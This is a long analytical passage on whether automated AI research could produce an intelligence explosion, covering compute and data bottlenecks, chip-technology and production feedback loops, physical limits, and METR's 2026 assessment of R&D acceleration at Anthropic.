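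Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's benchmark index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

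The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. There was then no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

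However, the gain from the latest point could differ a lot from the average over all 16. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, as it did between earlier generations of models. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. That is an extreme case, but a much milder rise could still take the gain past the threshold within a few more releases. The calculation supports the view that the loop was below the threshold on average from early 2025 to mid-2026, but it can't show how far below it the loop was at the end.

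The answer is less certain because no company publishes how much of its research budget it spends on running AI researchers. That share affects both the return to research and the response of research to capability, and it is probably rising fast. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the part of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than the assumed threefold a year but efficiency is not, the return to research has fallen below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

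Crossing the threshold might also bring only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI is likely to help most with work that a computer can quickly check, such as speeding up the low-level code that runs a model on its chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its efficiency. Progress could accelerate while AI worked through such improvements, then slow because the rest of the research still depended on people. A new spurt could start when AI became good at another part of the research, perhaps designing new kinds of network, where each idea takes longer and costs more to test.

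## Whether computing power and slow tasks would stop the software path

AI research is largely experimental. To test an idea for a better training method, researchers train a model with it and see whether the model improves, which uses compute. If the number of AI researchers rose enormously while compute stayed fixed, they might spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas.

People argued about this long before AI could do research. In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg listed seven possible limits on how fast intelligence could amplify itself: economic growth, investment, the gathering of evidence by experiment, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), an essay by Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, responded to each one. It argued that laboratories are short of good scientists, that it would be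 a strange coincidence if experiments were also already running at their maximum speed, and that more scientists would therefore find ways to speed them up.

This is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because a company that can spend money on either scientists or equipment will keep buying whichever helps more until it is short of both. Loosemore and Goertzel also wrote that if an AI's own software proved too difficult to improve, it could move to faster hardware instead, an option the software path lacks.

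### Ten times the researchers, the same experiments

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other, like buses and bus drivers. Suppose an AI company gets ten times as many researchers but can run only as many experiments as before, and that researchers and experiments contribute equally to begin with. Research becomes 5.5 times as fast (the average of 10 and 1) if the two are perfect substitutes, but no faster if they are perfect complements.

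Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It measures how far a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes by 1%. With the number of experiments fixed at 1 and L times as many researchers, the usual formula for the pace of research is

pace = (½ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
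|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | No change | No change |
| About 0.7 | 2.4 times faster | 4.9 times | About 6 times |
| About 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No ceiling |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 times | 500 times | No ceiling |

The dividing line is σ = 1. Below it, research has a maximum speed that no number of researchers can exceed, and diminishing returns then slow progress. Suppose the maximum is 32 times today's pace, unlimited AI researchers arrive at once, and each doubling of software quality takes twice as much research as the last. If the next doubling would take people 4.5 months, the AI researchers finish it in about four days. But the sixth doubling takes 32 times as much research as the first, so it takes 4.5 months, and the seventh takes nine. The company gets nearly two years of progress at today's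 pace from the first five doublings, in under four and a half months, but by the seventh doubling progress is slower than it is today.

Whitfill and Wu derived a general rule for when an explosion can happen with fixed compute. If σ is above 1, compute does not matter in the long run, and an explosion depends on whether the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

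### One set of records, two answers

Sceptics had borrowed values of σ from other industries, such as 0.7 for workers and machines in American manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it for AI research, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covered one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from financial statements or job advertisements, and the price of compute from the cost of renting AI chips.

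Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that could not replace researchers with compute would have bought only a little more compute per employee and spent a growing share of its money on staff. These companies bought so much more compute per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58, well within the range that indicates substitutes.

The estimate falls to −0.10 if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute. Whitfill and Wu measured that number as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's main models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

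The same records can support both answers. Suppose a company spends a growing share of its budget on compute while compute becomes ten times cheaper and the largest training run becomes a hundred times bigger. An experiment of fixed size now costs a tenth as much, but one that uses 1% of the largest run's compute costs ten times as much. Someone who counts raw compute will conclude that the company is switching to the input that got cheaper, while someone who counts near-frontier experiments will conclude that it is paying more for something it cannot do without.

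Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, from OpenAI in 2024, when it was a third of training compute. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for OpenAI in 2024, with only 10% of research and development compute going to final training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the true ratio was constant. If it was, using the wrong value would do no harm.

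The estimate of 2.58 uses better data and held up in most of the checks, but it fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when the price of compute was calculated differently. Accounting for the size of training runs also changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

### Whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs

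The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment must be to be useful. Better algorithms let a company run more experiments of a given kind on the same computers, but Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms also make the main training run more efficient in the same proportion. If a new idea must be tested at, say, 1% of the scale of the main run, a company with fixed compute can never run more of those tests, however good its algorithms become. But if tests of a fixed size are enough, the company can run more of them as its algorithms improve.

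Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a historical argument for the second possibility. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell a lot. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against perfect complements. It is weaker evidence about an explosion with fixed compute, because some of the measured progress seems to have depended on training runs getting larger (see the previous section).

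Researchers can also extrapolate from very small models to large ones. They already predict some properties this way, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. Extrapolation is riskier for a new kind of design. For example, a researcher restricted to small experiments might have underrated the transformer.

Forethought also criticises the estimates of σ from other industries. They come mostly from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher at a company to the level of its best would make progress six times faster. The objection about the narrow range is strong, but it mainly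 shows that nobody knows σ under these conditions, and doesn't by itself make a high value likely.

Forethought makes its positive case by asking how fast software could improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today with no extra compute. These researchers could stop failing experiments early, speed up every piece of code and design much more informative tests. Forethought thinks it is implausible that the maximum would be below ten times today's pace, and most likely that it would be above 30 times. A maximum above 30 corresponds to a σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would hardly matter at first but might matter a great deal later. Even so, the two ends of the range differ threefold in the table above once there are a thousand times as many researchers.

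Forethought's overall estimate is a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. That is a very high threshold, since the same gain would take more than ten years if efficiency kept tripling every year. A smaller explosion should therefore be more likely.

### Data without automatic checking

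Models have learned mostly from text that people put on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems better than they are.

Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming. A model attempts many problems, a computer checks the answers, and the developers train the model on the results. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. It suits biology much less, because checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

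A shortage of data might therefore limit an explosion to some kinds of work without preventing it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an acceleration only in work that is easy to check, such as optimizing algorithms, much of mathematics and most programming.

Data could still limit the loop if most apparent software gains actually come from better data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill say that finding this could make them think an explosion is less likely. But they add that AI systems might also improve the data by filtering it, checking it and inventing new problems to train on.

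### The last tenth of the work

Even with plenty of compute and data, AI might be unable to do some research tasks. According to the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI can speed up research depends on three things: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

The simplest calculation is the one behind Thorstad's bottleneck objection, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies it to science. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

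1/(1 − f + f/S).

Take a project of 100 days in which people must still do 10 days of the work, with no way to hurry them:

- If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days and is 5.3 times faster.
- If AI works a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days and is 9.2 times faster.
- If AI works infinitely fast, the project takes 10 days and is 10 times faster.

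If 10% of the work remains unautomated, the work as a whole can speed up at most tenfold, and most of that gain arrives before AI is a hundred times faster than people.

The cap on the speedup rises if AI keeps taking over tasks. It is 20-fold when humans still do 5% of the work and 100-fold when they do 1%. If the human share halved every year, the cap would double every year, so acceleration could continue even if AI never took over everything.

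Amdahl's law is also the most restrictive case, because it assumes that extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for scarce human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that tasks can partly substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.61, and that people can move to the tasks AI cannot do. If those make up 10% of tasks, the cap is about 370 rather than 10, and each halving of that share raises it nearly sixfold.

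However, research reaches the cap only if AI labour is unlimited. With fixed compute, automating more tasks spreads the same AI labour more thinly. In the model, an explosion therefore requires both the cap and efficiency (the amount of research that AI gets from a unit of compute) to more than double each time the total research done so far doubles. The paper estimates 3.45 doublings for the cap (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Across many simulations, with values drawn from the uncertainty in each input, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

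This suggests that hard-to-automate tasks are a smaller obstacle than Amdahl's law implies, but the evidence is indirect. The 3.45 figure comes from the growth of METR's time horizon and an assumption about how many very long tasks research contains. Tasks may be hard to automate for reasons other than length, for example because they need judgement that no benchmark measures. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the 49% is not an overall probability of an explosion.

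### Training runs that take months

The main training run of a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation of AI needs a run of that length, a company can complete at most four generations a year. To fit ten years of progress at today's pace into one year, the company would need each generation to bring two and a half years' worth. That isn't impossible, but the long generation time would rule out the rapid small steps that make the software path look fast.

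Companies do not have to train a new model from scratch for every improvement. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Forethought argued in its earlier report that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so a company could keep shortening both. A company that doubles its efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time.

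A company can also keep the training run at three months and get a better model, but it cannot use the whole gain for both a shorter run and a better model. Companies competing to have the strongest model may prefer the longer run. Post-training avoids that choice, but developers who keep improving one model this way might run out of useful changes. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much long runs would slow progress.

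### How many researchers can work at once

A company could have ample compute and fully automated research and still be unable to use all its researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that the tools available at any moment limit how much research effort can be useful.

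In AI research, the limit comes from waiting and from coordination. The waiting, which Ho and Whitfill pointed to, remains because more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make any single experiment finish sooner. Coordination matters because a million researchers need different plans, a way to learn from each other's results and someone to combine their work.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and results without years of training. But they also share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. Automation might therefore raise the limit a long way in one jump, after which everything depends on how quickly it keeps rising:

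- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the earlier models hold and an explosion depends on r.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to keep growth exponential, automation gives a higher growth rate that does not go on increasing.

On this account, a value of r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a value above 1 no longer guarantees one. Past research is little help in choosing between the three cases. Trammell thinks research was usually short of researchers rather than ways to use them, so the limit on using them seldom had a visible effect.

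### Experiments that could decide the matter

A company could test several of these disputed points. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much the researchers improve the software. If those with a tenth of the compute achieved nearly as much, compute would look like a weak bottleneck. The experimenters would also have to test algorithms that worked in small training runs in large ones, since an improvement that disappears at scale is of little use. Ho and Whitfill also suggest measuring how much software progress comes from data by controlling which algorithms and training data each model uses. Existing studies rely on published papers, where both usually changed together.

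Cunningham and colleagues propose varying the number of researchers as well as the compute, which would measure σ more directly. Doing this with people is expensive, so they suggest using AI agents instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would add little but doubling both would nearly double progress, the two are complements.

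However, answers about doubling would be poor evidence about a thousandfold increase, for the same reason that factory data are. AI agents make it practical to test the larger range. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of them one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. The experimenters could see when extra agents began to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools postponed that point. If they also held the compute for experiments fixed, they could check for the ceiling that a σ below 1 implies.

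Such a test would still use small models, so it wouldn't show whether the agents' discoveries would work in the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on that point, and only the few companies that can afford such runs could check it.

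## AI that designs chips and builds chip factories

A shortage of compute can only stop the software path because that path treats the stock of computing hardware as fixed. AI might also help people make better chips, or more of them. Davidson had already studied the software path for Forethought, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, set it beside two hardware loops:

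- In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips. It takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the lithography machines that print them.
- In the chip production loop, AI increases the number of chips. Robots mine the raw materials, transport them, build the factories and run them.

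In both hardware loops, more compute lets companies run more AI researchers or train better ones, which then design better chips or robots.

### How long each cycle takes

The main delay in the software loop is training a leading AI model, which takes about three months. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but it takes much longer to print enough of them to matter. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories need about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist.

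Suppose a new design makes chips twice as fast, and after a year there are as many new chips as old ones. Total compute is then three times its starting level. It would have doubled with the old design, so the better design has added only 50%. A software improvement that doubled efficiency would have helped every existing chip almost at once. AI companies can benefit from the new chips sooner by using them for their largest training runs first.

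Some improvements in chip technology take longer still. If ASML invents a better lithography machine, it has to build the machine and install it in a factory before the machine can print chips. The production loop is the slowest, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Production is probably also the last of the three that AI could take over. AI companies can record their own software research and train models on it, but much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and the experiments are physical. Production adds manual work all along the supply chain, and robotics has been a relatively slow area of AI. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a reason to expect production to follow sooner. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so the machinery already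 works when controlled competently, and an AI that could do every remote job could presumably control it that well. Robot labour would then arrive sooner, but the robots would still have to build the factories.

### Three types of explosion

The loops add up, because the earlier ones keep running when the later ones begin. That gives three likely types of explosion.

| Type | Loops it needs | Longest wait | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
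|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 3 months | About 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months | About 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | All three | Years | About 90% | 10²³-fold |

The chances are conditional on full automation and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the overall chances are lower. They depend on estimates of r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of input. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

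For software, Davidson and colleagues use an estimated ratio of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, the historical ratio is about 5, and the Moore's law figures that Thorstad used against Bostrom imply the same. But the chip ratio covers all inputs to hardware research, including equipment, and AI would at first supply only the thinking. Davidson and colleagues therefore give the chip technology loop only a 65% chance of being strong enough on its own.

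They put the production loop at 80%. If robots can build everything a robot economy needs, twice as many robots can build twice as much, which gives a ratio of 1 before anyone improves the robots. Scarce raw materials could pull the ratio below 1, though better technology has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

These percentages are judgements, and the combined ones are fairly cautious. If the software and chip technology loops succeeded or failed independently, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one was strong enough alone. The 75% estimate for the pair makes sense only if one loop failing makes the other more likely to fail.

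An explosion may therefore still be possible even if the software path stalls. If it stalls for lack of compute to run experiments, more and better chips remove that obstacle. New hardware also gives software researchers something new to work on. If the software path stalls because AI can't do some of the research, the hardware loops help less, because they need that ability too.

### When two weak loops are enough

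Two loops can also produce an explosion when neither would do so alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy as an innovation network, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. They add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column about this work, this means that a dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately bring back more than a dollar of output.

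The simplest case has two kinds of research, software and chip technology, and one automated workforce that does both. Doubling the research effort produces r_S doublings of software efficiency and r_H doublings of chip performance. The size of the workforce depends on the two multiplied together, so it doubles r_S + r_H times. Progress accelerates if

r_S + r_H > 1.

The opening section's toy model can show how this works. In its fizzle, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. Suppose half of the AI systems now work on chips, chip research gets harder at the same rate as software research, and its first doubling also takes two months. After two months the software is twice as efficient and the chips are twice as fast, so the workforce is four times as large instead of twice. Each further doubling still needs three times the research of the last, but the next ones take only 1.5 months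 and then 1.1, as in the toy model's explosion. Each loop has an r of about 0.63, which is too low for an explosion on its own, but the sum is about 1.26, which is high enough.

The example leaves out the wait for new chips. If replacing the stock of chips took a year, the chip doublings could not come every few weeks, however good the designs were.

In the economists' simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. That share seems surprisingly small, but a rough calculation with the simple formula suggests why it could matter. If AI does 5% of chip research, doubling AI labour might have a twentieth of the effect of doubling everything. With the historical ratio of 5, that still adds 0.25 to the sum, so software needs an r above 0.75 instead of 1.

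The singularity itself is harder to believe. Ord has shown that singular growth is harder to reach than such models suggest, because each cycle of a feedback loop takes time, and hardware cycles take the longest. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough, but whether it would is an open question. Their model is good evidence that estimates of r for software alone can miss an explosion, but its estimate of six years deserves much less weight.

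### How much room hardware has left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) explains where the last column of the table comes from. Chip technology accounts for a factor of about 10⁶, measured in calculations per joule. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, so one joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits. A simple calculation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³, around three million times fewer. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed the 3 × 10¹⁹ limit.

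Ordinary chips can use very little of that room for improvement. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the present technology can still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000. Forethought uses 200, which is fewer than eight doublings. After that, the loop would depend on AI inventing a different kind of computer, and the historical ratio of 5 is weak evidence of how hard that would be.

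The factor for production, about 10⁵, is limited by available energy. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity at the time of the estimate. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy captures today. Collecting all of the sun's output from space would raise the limit by another factor of a billion.

The software figure of 10¹² is the least secure. It is based on a guess, made before GPT-6 existed, that training GPT-6 would take 100,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Multiplying that by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, for the ways in which learning could be more efficient than a human's, gives a range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵. In orders of magnitude, 10¹² is the middle of that range.

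Davidson and colleagues estimate that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that pattern held, better chip technology would add about two more steps of that size, and expanding chip production on Earth would add slightly less than two.

### Factories, machine tools and electricity

We can't infer from such distant physical limits how fast anyone could approach them. Binder estimated the speed from official US tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that AI and robots could do all the work, that production methods stayed as they were in 2017, and that the economy reinvested everything it could. Under these assumptions, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, it would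 double every 20 months.

The robots would not be a large expense. One that cost $30,000 and replaced a worker on $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of work around the clock. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Robots could staff them, so investment would probably grow quickly.

Growth would be slower at first, because the economy has few autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

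Even the later pace is a smaller change for AI than for the economy as a whole, because sales of AI chips were already doubling every year with human workers. An automated economy that doubled annually could sustain that growth for much longer than people could, but it would not speed it up. Raising energy capture 3,000-fold takes between 11 and 12 doublings, which would take more than a decade at Binder's pace. This is exponential growth, with an exponent p of 1, and would not fit years of AI progress into months. For that, AI would also have to shorten the time it takes to build things.

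Binder deliberately leaves out new technology, so his estimate may well be too low. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute will eventually double every day, partly because fruit flies, each with a small brain, can multiply their numbers in days. But a fly grows from food that other organisms have already made, and nobody can load new software into its brain. The comparison shows that physics allows some computing machinery to be copied quickly, but it doesn't show that a chip factory could copy itself.

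There are also reasons to think the estimate is too high for chips. Industry tables group very different machines into one category, so the measured output of machinery can double while the supply of one indispensable type, such as ASML's lithography machines, does not. Binder's answer to bottlenecks, as with software research, is that people can move to the tasks AI cannot do. This does not help if the missing input is a machine that takes years to make.

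### Chip design in 2026

AI already does part of the work in the chip technology loop. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, launched seven specialised AI agents in September 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). AI companies have also begun to use such tools on the chips that run their AI. *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Shilov, 2026) gives OpenAI's Jalapeño chip as an example.

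Architect Labs has gone furthest. According to *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* ("the world's first chip designed entirely by AI"), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, two engineers wrote a specification for an AI chip called Redwood, and the company's AI system designed and checked it in under two weeks. An AI model running on Redwood then found ways to improve the chip's timing and low-level code, completing a very small feedback loop. But the design was running on a reconfigurable test chip, and nobody had yet manufactured it. Redwood's reported lead over an Nvidia product is a projection, and that product is a small computer for robots and similar devices, not the kind of chip used to train leading models.

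AI is still unreliable at this work when tested on a wider range of designs. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six AI agents on 33 tasks that ran from a written specification to a physical layout. 25% of the digital designs and 35% of the analog ones met the requirements. The agents struggled with decisions at one stage that caused problems at another, and they sometimes failed to keep a working design while trying to improve it. In a benchmark from Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents, the best agent ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

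Mistakes also cause longer delays than in software, since a fault that survives until manufacture can waste months. Design is the quickest part of the loop and the easiest to automate. None of these results concerns the research at TSMC or ASML, where progress depends on physical experiments and largely unwritten knowledge.

### What people outside would see

A full-stack explosion would be hard to hide, because its early effects would show up in ordinary economic statistics years before robots had built most of the new capacity. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. Idle factories would reopen, and factory employment might rise for a while.

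At first, though, it would look like any other investment boom. Clearer signs would be factories raising output without hiring, and the world's stock of AI chips taking less time to double. Successive doublings in twelve, nine and seven months would be strong evidence of acceleration.

An AI-technology explosion would be harder to see, because the same factories would make better chips. Outsiders might notice shorter gaps between chip generations, or unusually large improvements when new chips went on sale. Replacing the stock of chips takes about a year, so they might have about that much warning, or less if one AI company kept the best chips for itself.

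More people could notice and object to an explosion that involved making chips than to one in software alone, which could take place inside one American company. Better chips would also need firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a full-stack explosion might depend heavily on countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. Binder doubts that objections would stop such an explosion for long, because a country that refused the robots would fall behind one that allowed them.

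How much warning people would get from hardware expansion depends mostly on how far software progresses first. Davidson and colleagues describe a rapid scenario in which software alone raises effective compute a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in chipmaking. New factories would then appear only after AI had far surpassed people, too late to serve as a warning. In their gradual scenario, AI becomes greatly superhuman only after a long industrial expansion, which leaves years to react. In their bumpy scenario, a limited burst of software progress is followed by a slowdown, and then progress accelerates again as the hardware feedback loops take effect. People who mistook the slowdown for the end of the explosion might stop preparing just as the factories were being built.

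## What was measured at Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders can't see software progress inside an AI company until the company releases something. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let a team from METR examine its internal records. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

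At that pace, one year brings as much progress as two years did before. This is well short of an intelligence explosion, though an explosion would have to pass through such a stage.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Two of the four lead authors, Cunningham and Whitfill, had already studied the economics of the software feedback loop. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. According to METR's list, reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic also supplied data on both main stages of training, the compute it used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

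According to Park (2026), in *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* ("METR's assessment of AI R&D acceleration inside Anthropic"), METR had to ask for each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and had no access to them. It gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on 22 October, and the public received a shorter version.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from that version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

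METR took no payment, although it used free computing from Anthropic to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists further complications. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that the main estimate is wrong, but outsiders cannot check the most important parts.

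### Twice the earlier rate

METR defines acceleration as the ratio of two growth rates. If a score used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the acceleration is 2. For exponential growth, the ratio uses logarithms, so going from threefold to ninefold growth a year is also an acceleration of 2.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. AECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR included unreleased models and dated each one by the day most of Anthropic's staff could use it.

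| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The confidence interval makes the result look firmer than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

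METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The team also gave weight to redacted evidence when it settled on "about twice", and its members did not all agree.

The shape of the curve is also debatable. The unreleased models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, and otherwise continued as before, though Mowshowitz points out that one could say so from the public models alone. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well.

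The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR's report. The blogger points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar change in 2024. Their scores began to rise about twice as fast when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time, and perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the change at OpenAI, so they may not be needed to explain the one at Anthropic either.

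This fits the public data well. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but OpenAI's also lasted, so the duration doesn't show that AI is responsible. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about what was keeping the pace up by October 2026, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence on that.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

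To attribute progress to AI, METR compares the current growth rate with the rate Anthropic would have achieved in October 2026 without using AI, which nobody can observe. Park reports an invented example in which a measure used to double every year, now grows ninefold a year, and would grow threefold without AI. Progress is then about 3.2 times as fast as before (log 9/log 2), but only twice as fast as it would be without AI (log 9/log 3).

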